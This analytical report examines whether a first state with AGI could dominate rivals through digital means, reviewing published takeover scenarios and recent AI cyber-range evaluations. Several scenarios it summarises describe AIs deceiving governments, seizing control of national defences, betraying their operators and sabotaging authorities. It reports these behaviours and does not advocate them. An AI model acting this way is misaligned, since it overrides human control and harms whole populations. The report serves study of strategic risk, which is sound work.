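# How the First State with AGI Might Dominate Its Rivals by Digital Means

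## The claim, its terms and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a human can. Companies in the United States and China say they are trying to build it, and several strategists, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expect it to upset the balance of power between states. Most of them have weapons in mind. In a narrower version of their argument, the first state to have AGI could dominate its rivals by digital means, without conquering them.

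That leading state, whichever it turned out to be, would use the networks its rivals depend on to read their messages, track their forces and shape what their citizens and officials believe. It could also cut off their payments or electricity. A rival government would keep its flag, army and borders, but it would have to give way whenever a dispute mattered enough.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the wider family of such views the "dominance doctrine". Its adherents hold that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will gain enough of an edge to neutralise everyone else's defences with little effort. They usually expect this to happen through new weapons, such as drone swarms, missile defences that cancel nuclear deterrence, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. The digital version leaves out most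 of these weapons. This makes it less bloody, but in one respect harder to establish, because the rival's weapons still exist at the end.

### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ enough to change the argument. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define AGI as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and they acknowledge that some researchers avoid the term. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a much stricter definition, which requires a system to be at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A state with AGI in the first sense has an enormous, cheap workforce, while a state with AGI in the second sense has the equal of the best codebreaker and the best propagandist alive, in as many copies as its computers can run.

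Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans in nearly every field. Much of the writing on dominance is about superintelligence rather than AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) focuses on superintelligence because a state's advantage from AGI might come from spreading it through the economy rather than from building it first, and other states could then keep up by spreading it too. Anyone who claims that AGI alone would bring dominance therefore has a harder case to argue, or is assuming that AGI leads quickly to something stronger.

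No system available at the end of 2026 clearly meets either definition of AGI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the abilities useful for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can finish test tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models do less well on everyday work. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to company figures in the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong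 (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Models are strong in cybersecurity, where OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra at its "Critical" level, according to a safety document that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A lead is the time between the leading state reaching a capability and a rival reaching the same one. Its value depends on how much the leader can do in that time.

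The leader has to convert an AI capability into wealth, military strength or influence over others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the chain that believers have in mind: AGI automates most or all labour, large groups of AGI systems then speed up economic growth and invention, and economic and technological superiority becomes military superiority. Each step takes time and physical resources. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, points out that a new weapon may need electrical power and slow, costly experiments as well as intelligence, and that armed forces may struggle to integrate it with what they already have. Much of the appeal of digital means is that they shorten the chain, since a program can be copied at once and run on networks that already exist.

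Coercion is getting a rival to act, or to refrain, by threatening harm it can avoid by complying. If the harm will come anyway, the rival has no reason to comply. The rival also has to know about the threat. pimpale separates public capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, which a state can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which stop working once others know of them. Threatening to use a public capability may be enough, but a covert one is useful only if it does its damage. Many of the things a state can do through networks seem covert in this sense, because an intruder who announces its access to a power grid gives the operator a reason to look for it. So a state could do great harm through networks and still be rather bad at coercion.

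The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the last term, decisive strategic advantage, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". For a state, this means enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals if it chooses. Bostrom distinguished having the advantage from being willing to use it, but pimpale counts only an actor with both the ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's progress towards stronger technology while continuing its own. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter test, requiring effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents.

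EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination can also require much more than the ability to threaten destruction. This distinction is central to the digital claim. A state that could wreck any rival's economy, but would lose its own cities to nuclear retaliation if it did, does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A state can be ahead of its rivals, able to coerce them on some issues, or able to impose terms on everyone. Evidence that a state has reached one of these levels is not evidence that it has reached the next.

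The United States' lead in computing power is an example of being ahead. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models.) This fivefold lead did not by itself force Beijing to do anything.

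A state can coerce a rival on some issues only if the rival depends on something the state can withhold. Segal describes how AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing or models in a dispute over taxation or content moderation, and a government with authority over those companies could order them to do so. A small country whose hospitals and tax office ran on foreign models might well give way on the tax, but it would be much less likely to give up territory. The leverage is about as strong as the harm the rival would suffer by going without, which may be slight for a country with tolerable models of its own.

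A state would be imposing terms on everyone if it ordered every other AI programme in the world to close and they complied. Amadori and colleagues describe this use of a decisive strategic advantage, in which the holder stops all other programmes by threat or force and so makes its position permanent.

The nearest historical comparison counts against the claim. From the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, by pimpale's account, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Senior officers argued for a preventive war, but Eisenhower recoiled from the expected death toll. Diplomacy also failed. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, collapsed when Stalin recognised that the American-aligned West could easily outvote the Soviet bloc.

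Readers argued under a reading-group post by KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, about whether the United States could have imposed its terms on the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic bombs. One thought that atomic attacks on Soviet cities, with new bombs arriving quickly, might have brought world domination. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already lost much of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. Nobody can settle that counterfactual, but the United States did hold the strongest weapon of its age alone for years without getting its main rival to accept its terms.

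### The five means

Negele and colleagues write that experts expect more capable AI to provide levers including economic coercion, surveillance and influence. The claim about digital dominance involves five means.

- Infrastructure control is the ability to disrupt or switch off the power grids, telecommunications, cloud services and software that a rival depends on, often at a chokepoint, a part of a network that many depend on and that one party can deny to others.
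- Interception is the collection and reading of a rival's communications and electronic emissions, which governments call signals intelligence.
- Sensing is finding and following forces, vehicles and people from space and from the digital traces they leave.
- Financial control is the power to watch, block or freeze the payments and assets of a rival and of those who trade with it.
- Persuasion is changing what foreign citizens and officials believe or do, often through influence operations, organised state efforts that usually hide their source.

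Interception and sensing provide information but do not coerce anyone by themselves. Control of infrastructure or finance can inflict harm, and persuasion can weaken a rival's will to resist.

### The argument in five premises

In its general form Bostrom's argument is short. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique, reduces it to a chain of propositions, beginning with the idea that a system with enough intelligence relative to others will have a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find a similar step in the case for racing to AGI: whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains such an advantage. That step is too large to test in one piece. For a state that relies on digital means, it breaks into five premises:

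1. One state gets AGI first and keeps a useful lead.
2. That state can direct its AI.
3. AGI makes each of the five means much stronger than the defences against it.
4. The means together achieve what none achieves alone.
5. Rivals cannot deter, disrupt, disconnect or catch up in time.

To impose terms on everyone, a state needs all five premises to hold. Even if each is likely, all five together may not be. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented figure for illustration), all five would hold about one time in three. Coercion on some issues requires much less. A modest lead and one strong means of coercion might be enough against a dependent country.

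The disagreement about the lead is mostly about speed. Amadori and colleagues set out the believers' reasoning that once AI does most AI research, a state's pace depends on how good its AI already is, so even a small gap widens by itself. pimpale thinks this is less likely with present technology, because large language models need long training. Going from human level to far beyond it would take months to years at best, rather than the hours or weeks imagined by people who first worried about this in the early 2010s, and several states might be making that progress at once. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) likewise holds that a small lead is usually not enough for decisive power. There is now some evidence that AI can speed up AI research. METR investigated the AI company Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate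 between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mainly because AI was doing AI research, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 times to 3 times. Such an acceleration helps a leader keep its lead only if its rivals do not speed up too.

According to Amadori and colleagues, premise 2 divides the dominance doctrine from the view that superintelligent AI will escape human control and destroy or disempower everyone. The two camps expect much the same progress but disagree about whether the winner would control its AI. Katzke and Futerman add that an advantage is decisive only if capabilities rise too fast for rivals to match, and that the theoretical risk of losing control is highest during such a rise. Evidence that makes a decisive lead more believable will therefore tend to make control of the AI less believable.

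Premise 3 compares attack with defence, so statements about how good AI has become at attacking address only half of it. If intruders and defenders both improve tenfold, the intruders may be no better off, and rivals without AGI will still have capable AI of their own. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions whether cyberattacks would be enough for strategic control, and whether a project could gain such control through propaganda and manipulation, without physical attack, cyberattack or economic advantage.

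The digital claim depends most on premise 4. pimpale lists cyberweapons and social engineering (deceiving people into giving up access or information) alongside drone swarms and biological weapons, each as a route that might be sufficient alone for a decisive advantage. A believer in digital dominance can grant that no single digital means is sufficient and still argue that several might be sufficient together. Interception might reveal which minister is wavering, financial pressure might make holding out harder, and persuasion might turn the minister's voters against enduring the hardship. Whether such effects add up or interfere with each other is a separate question from how strong each one is.

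The hardest obstacle to dominating rivals is their second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. Katzke and Futerman hold that any decisive military advantage requires the ability to undermine nuclear deterrence, and that states which see the danger early can interfere before the leading state is ready. According to pimpale, the leading state would have to ensure that the rival's leaders are unable or unwilling to retaliate, that their weapons fail to launch, or that the retaliation no longer does harm that matters. None of the five digital means shields a city from a missile that gets through, but they do bear on the first two of these. Sensing might find submarines and mobile launchers, and an attack on command networks might stop a launch order from arriving.

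A rival can defend itself against most of the five digital means by disconnecting, which would not stop an invading army. Those means work only while the rival is connected to a network, bank or news feed that someone else can reach. Disconnecting would be expensive, and it would not prevent satellites from observing the rival from space.

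## Published versions of the scenario

No state uses all five means in the best-known texts about a first mover with advanced AI. Most of these texts combine one or two digital means with new weapons, and several end with the AI in charge. A master's thesis by an American army officer comes closest to a full account of digital dominance, but in his scenario a technology executive rather than a government controls the AI.

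### The fullest account

In *Singularity Race*, Hopkins (2022) asks how an adversary could use superintelligence to replace the United States as the dominant world power. He wrote the thesis at the US Army Command and General Staff College to expose American weaknesses, so he chose the assumptions he thought carried the most risk. He assumes that AGI arrives by 2035 and grows into superintelligence by 2040, that an adversary gets it first and nobody else obtains it, and that the system has no motives of its own and carries out its controller's wishes. The scenario therefore assumes both the adversary's lead and its control of the AI (premises 1 and 2).

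From there he infers thirteen capabilities the system could have, based on the abilities any AGI would need, expert knowledge of fields like psychology and computer science, and things AI could already do in 2022, such as faking a voice or a face. He arranges the capabilities in three tiers, and each one in the upper tiers depends on something lower down.

Most of the structure depends on what he calls network dominance, which is permanent, hidden access to a network with the power to read and alter everything on it. This combines interception and infrastructure control. Access to enough phones, city cameras and logistics systems then gives the AI a live picture of the world, which is a form of sensing, and enough personal detail to write propaganda for individual readers. If the AI also controls most of the important news networks, hardly anyone can contradict it. The top tier consists of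 giving false orders to real organisations, such as a navy, and raising an insurgent force among the rival's own citizens.

Hopkins tells the scenario as a story, "Operation Daedalus". In January 2036 protesters whom the AI has manipulated burn down a Californian laboratory that was close to building a rival system, and the laboratory's backups vanish. By 2038 a New York newspaper has found hundreds of fake articles under its reporters' names, many of them presenting war with China as righteous and inevitable. In April 2040 the AI phones a Chinese general and an American admiral at night, impersonating someone each of them knows and trusts, and the two countries go to war. Seven months later American militiamen, who believe that a senator is directing them through a phone app, surround government buildings. With the great powers in chaos, the executive who owns the AI presents it to the United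 Nations, where it offers to run the world better than human leaders have.

According to Hopkins, a state that controlled the AI would have the same objectives as the executive in his scenario. It would protect the AI, stop anyone else from building one, weaken the great powers and keep improving the system until nobody could catch up.

The thesis is most useful on premise 4, because Hopkins explains how one means makes another more effective. The AI reads an organisation's messages and learns how its people talk, so a false order sounds genuine. The officers who receive the order have already seen false news that makes it plausible, and neither the interception nor the propaganda would be enough by itself to move a fleet.

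These links also make the plan fragile. Hopkins acknowledges that every capability in his story depends on network dominance or benefits greatly from it. He thinks cutting internet connections, perhaps across a whole country, may be the only workable defence. He expects false orders to work only briefly, since the AI cannot stop officers from talking face to face.

His case for the insurgency is thin. He starts from a poll in which 7 percent of Americans agreed with an extreme conspiracy theory, lowers the figure to 3.4 percent to allow for sampling error, and still gets over 11 million people who might be open to radicalisation. A tenth of them would outnumber the country's 700,000 or so full-time police. But agreeing with a conspiracy theory in a poll is little evidence that someone would attack a courthouse. The scenario also depends on a war between two nuclear powers in which neither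 uses a nuclear weapon, which seems unlikely.

Hopkins left out finance because he limited himself to military and information power. He recommends it for later research and notes that the same access would let an AI manipulate stock markets and steal from banks. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai takeover using space assets*, includes finance. In it, a superintelligence compromises hundreds of satellites and uses them to watch the ground, predict or manipulate markets, control communications and broadcasting, and pressure populations and powerful individuals. But the AI does this for itself, and no state benefits.

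### Winning by speed

Hopkins's AI needs nearly five years of hidden work, but in an older argument, set out in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the first mover wins by moving too fast for anyone to respond. If the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes only days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish it before the next one begins. That project could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a government or an AI.

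In Bostrom's most detailed account of a takeover, an AI acts for itself. It improves its own abilities, prepares in secret, and comes into the open only when it is too strong to stop. Bostrom mostly expects it to win with new technology. He mentions that it might instead hijack political processes, manipulate financial markets, bias the flow of information or hack weapons, but suspects these routes would be slower. A state that had AGI but not this new technology would have more reason to choose them.

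In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner applies the argument to states. He expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws the comparison with the Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let an American-led coalition destroy the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce the same mismatch, and that even a few months might be enough.

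Two of the five means appear in the chapter: superhuman hacking, which would cripple much of the adversary's military force, and better sensors, which would find its quietest submarines and its mobile missile launchers. Aschenbrenner also describes hardware. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He claims that these measures together would defeat a nuclear deterrent. The Gulf War cannot support that claim, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The plan also needs an enormous amount of manufacturing, and Aschenbrenner acknowledges that many frictions could slow things down.

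In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a 2025 paper for the American research organisation RAND, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd call a single decisive invention a "wonder weapon". They define it as a capability that emerges suddenly from AGI and gives whoever has it first a decisive military advantage. Their example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that a single first strike leaves the enemy unable to strike back through networks. The enemy's nuclear forces might survive such a strike, however. Mitre and Predd present the wonder weapon as one of five problems that a government should prepare for, and they do not forecast that anyone will build it.

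The belief that such a weapon is possible could affect how governments act even if nobody builds one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

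*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, describes the race with specific dates. An American company automates its own AI research, and China steals one of its models in early 2027. Officials begin to worry that a lead of a few months could leave the other side defenceless against cyberattacks and propaganda. The story has two endings. In one, the AIs deceive both governments and eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the United States regains control of its AI and makes a deal with China, but China's AI secretly betrays its government. Around 2030 protests break out in China, the AI sabotages attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup follows.

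That second ending is the closest any of the well-known texts comes to digital dominance by a state. China's government falls without an invasion because it has come to depend on an AI that no longer serves it. This outcome requires China to make a serious mistake, since it has to hand its security to an AI whose loyalty it cannot check.

### Dependence instead of defeat

Other writers describe a slower process with no decisive moment, in which weaker countries come to rely on the leader's systems. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls this data colonialism in his 2024 book *Nexus*. Old empires took raw materials such as cotton from their colonies and sold back finished goods. In Harari's version, data flows to a hub such as San Francisco or Beijing, where companies use it to build algorithms that they sell back to the countries it came from. The hub may also acquire the private histories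 of a country's politicians, journalists and officers, which gives it leverage over them.

Harari's scenario combines interception, persuasion and control of infrastructure, none of which strictly requires AGI. It fits small countries best, because a large state with its own technology companies can keep much of its data at home, as China does.

RAND has published two scenarios in which a single state gains a lasting advantage of this slower kind. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, reviewed the literature, drafted a set of possible futures, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them into eight scenarios. They favored high-impact outcomes over likely ones. They also warn that most of their interviewees were AI experts, who may have paid too much attention to technical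 factors. The scenarios are useful as a list of what someone who expects such an outcome has to assume, but for these reasons they are not evidence that it will happen.

In "The New '90s", American companies reach AGI in close partnership with Washington. AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control of it instead of letting it spread. Foreign competitors are more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. AGI speeds up research in fields such as materials science and biology, which brings economic growth and military strength. The United States decides who may have access to AGI.

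Pavel and colleagues spell out what this requires:

- AI gives the advantage to attackers, which is why the government wants to control it directly.
- The United States depends on the rest of the world far less than in the other scenarios, and can keep the technology away from hostile states.
- American developers succeed in making AGI do what they intend.
- AGI does not undermine the state's legitimacy at home.
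- Adversaries end up too weak to challenge American leadership.

"The New '90s" concedes that its historical analogies are weak. The best it finds are the American victories in the Second World War and the Cold War, and Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution. Even in the 1990s, the period the scenario is named after, the United States did not impose terms on everyone, since Russia and China kept their own governments and nuclear weapons. Leverage in the scenario comes from control over access to AGI, and no one reads foreign messages or freezes foreign payments.

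In "Authoritarian Advantage", China leads in putting AGI to commercial and social use. It offers surveillance technology, infrastructure investment and shared computing power to countries in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, and gains influence over them. The United States struggles with disinformation, unemployment and unrest, and has less capacity to act abroad. Pavel and colleagues do not say who is behind the disinformation, so the scenario is not clearly a case of one state manipulating another's public.

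The scenario assumes that AGI suits authoritarian governments. It would help them allocate resources, watch their citizens and manage the social disruption caused by automation. It would also give rulers honest advice that subordinates are too frightened to give. Democracies would adopt AGI more slowly because of privacy laws and public consultation. Pavel and colleagues recall that many people in the West once wrongly feared that Soviet planning would outperform markets. The assumption that AGI would advise honestly seems the weakest part of the scenario, because a ruler who punishes bad news might well train an AI to flatter him too.

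### A war that neither state controls

The US–China story in Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for Marine Corps University Press, combines more of the digital means, but neither country wins. Zweibelson uses "AGI" for AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, which is closer to superintelligence. In the story, OpenAI announces a preliminary version in late 2026. China follows in 2027 through theft and reverse-engineering, and the US government seizes control of US companies' systems. Both countries then make extraordinary progress while preparing for war.

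By 2030 the American AGI has made nearly a century's worth of progress in several sciences and developed defences that can stop any incoming nuclear weapon. It insists that only it can protect the country from the Chinese AGI, and on 27 May 2030 it takes total control of American defences. Within twelve hours the Chinese AGI concludes that an attack is almost certain and responds. The two systems destroy each other, leaving nobody sure which side won, and the loss of nearly all advanced technology sets humanity back to the seventeenth century.

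Zweibelson calls this kind of conflict "phantasmal war". An AGI could carry out countless untraceable cyberattacks, collapse financial markets, flood social media with convincing fakes and paralyse infrastructure, all without conventional weapons. The main target would be a society's shared sense of what is real, and its army would never be deployed.

Zweibelson's scenario combines infrastructure control, financial disruption and persuasion in one campaign, which is closer to domination by digital means than Aschenbrenner's drones are. But unlike Hopkins, Zweibelson asserts the combination without working through it. A market crash and a flood of fakes might paralyse a society, or might unite it by convincing people that they were under attack. He also gives the attacker no way to stop once the rival gives in, which the campaign would need in order to be coercion rather than destruction.

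### What the writers argue and what they assume

Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team all argue that AI would speed up its own development, so one actor could gain a useful lead (premise 1). Hopkins assumes a lead and examines what would follow, as do Pavel and colleagues. CNAS (2026), a report from an American think tank, similarly assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, then examines US–China competition. In *AI 2027* and Zweibelson's article, both of which date their events, China closes much of the gap by theft. Aschenbrenner warns that China could do this in reality unless American laboratories improve their security.

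The writers disagree most about premise 2, that the state can direct its AI. Hopkins assumes it, as do Pavel and colleagues in "The New '90s" and "Authoritarian Advantage". Aschenbrenner thinks control is a hard problem, but that a comfortable lead would give time to solve it. Bostrom thinks control fails by default, and the plot of Zweibelson's story depends on control failing. *AI 2027* has one ending in which control succeeds and another in which it fails.

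Nearly all the published versions describe what an attacker with AI could do but give the defender little AI of its own (premise 3). Hopkins thinks the best protection against a hostile superintelligence would be another superintelligence, but he assumes that nobody except the attacker has one. Only Hopkins argues in detail that the means reinforce each other (premise 4).

Aschenbrenner and Hopkins both give reasons to think rivals could not respond in time (premise 5). Aschenbrenner argues that the rivals' nuclear forces would not survive, and Hopkins argues that nobody could find and destroy every copy of an AI spread across several countries. Both say less about what rivals might do before the AI is ready, which is the subject of *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

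In the table, "partly" marks a means that a text covers briefly or indirectly, and a dash marks one that plays no large part in the text.

| Text | Infrastructure | Interception | Sensing | Finance | Persuasion | Premises argued for | Premises assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | 3, 4, part of 5 | 1, 2 |
| *ai takeover using space assets* | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | 4 in outline | 3 |
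| Bostrom | partly | – | – | partly | partly | 1, 5 | 3 |
| Situational Awareness | yes | – | yes | – | – | 1, 3, 5 | 2, given enough time |
| Mitre and Predd's wonder weapon | yes | – | – | – | – | none | 1, 2, 3 |
| *AI 2027* | yes | – | – | – | partly | 1 | 3, 5 |
| Harari | yes | yes | – | – | yes | part of 4 | 1, 5 |
| Pavel and colleagues, "The New '90s" | partly | – | – | – | – | none | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
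| Pavel and colleagues, "Authoritarian Advantage" | partly | – | partly | – | partly | none | 1, 2, 5 |
| Zweibelson | yes | – | – | yes | yes | 3, 5 | 4 |

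## Controlling the infrastructure rivals depend on

A state can gain control of a rival's infrastructure by breaking into power, telecoms, cloud or satellite systems that the rival runs, or by owning systems that the rival uses and being able to withdraw them. Intrusion requires secrecy, and the intruder usually loses access once the operator discovers the intrusion. An owner can openly threaten to withdraw its systems, and it keeps this leverage until the rival finds another supplier.

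AGI would give an intruder far more skilled labour. It would also give an owner something new to withhold, which is the AI itself.

### What intruders have managed so far

The best-documented attacks on power grids took place in Ukraine. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours, but the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months. In December 2016 another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for roughly an hour. The security company Dragos concluded that the 2016 attackers had meant to damage equipment, which would have kept the power off much longer, but made mistakes. The US Justice Department later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks, neither of which is known to have won Russia any concession.

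About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, an attack on the American satellite company Viasat disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and across Europe. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating power. The satellite was unharmed, and within weeks Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The timing suggests that Russia wanted to disrupt Ukrainian communications during the first hours of the invasion, when its army could exploit even a temporary outage. A state trying to dominate its rivals without an army would have no means of exploiting such an outage before it was repaired.

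Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-backed group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water systems. In February 2024 US agencies reported that the group had had access to some of these systems for at least five years, and judged that it was preparing to disrupt them if a crisis broke out. No known outage has followed. China denies involvement. However, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that at a private meeting Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as a warning. If that is right, it is a rare case of a state using hidden access as a threat. The United States continued to arm Taiwan, and American utilities searched their systems for the intruders.

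### Why skilled labour has been the limit

These effects were small for the time they took. The 2015 attackers were inside the Ukrainian companies' networks for at least six months before they switched anything off.

A large operation needs specialists to find flaws that nobody else knows about, to understand the particular equipment in a power station or a telephone exchange, and to keep the access hidden while the target updates its systems. They have to redo much of this work for each target, since two electricity companies may use different machines and arrange them differently. A state with a few thousand qualified people therefore has to choose a few targets and hope that it still has access when the time comes to use it.

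AGI might shorten the time needed to prepare attacks on infrastructure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that preparing an attack on one utility takes ten years of specialist work, and that paralysing a large country means preparing a thousand such attacks. A state with 2,000 specialists would need five years, and would lose much of its early access in the meantime. With AGI equivalent to a million specialists, it could do the same work in under four days. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, used the same figure when he asked a Senate subcommittee what the US government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans.

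The four-day figure is too low, because adding workers cannot speed up some of the work. An intruder may have to wait weeks for an engineer to log in, or may need a copy of a rare machine to test on. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021) draws on Russian operations against Ukraine to argue that speed, intensity and control trade off against each other, so a hurried attack tends to be weaker or to have effects its planners did not intend. AI labour might ease this trade-off by doing careful work quickly, but it would not remove it, since nobody can fully rehearse an attack on a whole country's grid.

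Even if the attack worked, it would leave the rival's nuclear deterrent intact, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper classes an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure as a source of "subnuclear dominance", which would let the weapon's owner subdue opponents in many disputes. It reserves the term "strategic monopoly" for power that also overturns the nuclear balance.

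### What AI could do by December 2026

The most detailed public tests come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over by itself. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

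AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range about industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower resembles a power station more closely than an office network does, but nobody was defending it.

AISI also estimates how fast these abilities are growing. Its researchers take a set of narrower hacking tasks, work out how long each would take an expert, and calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 their estimate was 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

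The estimate is shaky for the hardest tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and for most of the set AISI relies on experts' guesses rather than measured times. The researchers also limit how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps the scores comparable but understates what a state with plenty of computing power could get from the same model.

On OpenAI's own scale, a model is "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and in September it rated the model Critical. An outside evaluation by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, was more reserved. *Assessing GPT-6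 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against any fully hardened one.

AISI published a harder test on 1 December. Its Zero Energy range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with strong security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

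GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price a thousand runs would cost $168,000, so expert labour is no longer scarce for this kind of task, at least in a simulation.

But the simulation left out much of what protects a real network:

- It had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and nobody, human or AI, responding to the intrusion.
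- AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it did not work well with the simulation.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and no old equipment.
- The models had only one narrow goal, administrative control of the research systems. They did not have to stay hidden for years or cause damage on command.

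Some of these omissions made the test easier, but the lack of old equipment probably made it harder. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The agency's Peter Haigh also warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

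The models may be weakest at evading detection. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored only 52 percent on evasion, compared with 51 percent for Sol. These results are limited evidence because they come from one company's tests. A state that wants to stay hidden in a rival's grid for years, as Volt Typhoon's hackers did in American systems, needs evasion more than the other skills.

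The safeguards on public models would not hold back a leading state. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in tests where people try to trick it, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the model harder for criminals to misuse, but a government with authority over the company could have the safeguards switched off, as they were for AISI's tests.

### Attack against repair

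An AI that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the system's owner. The owner has some advantages, since it can read its own code and test its systems openly, and a software company can send one repair to every customer. But the attacker needs to find only one flaw and can use it the same day, whereas a repair doesn't protect a system until the operator installs it.

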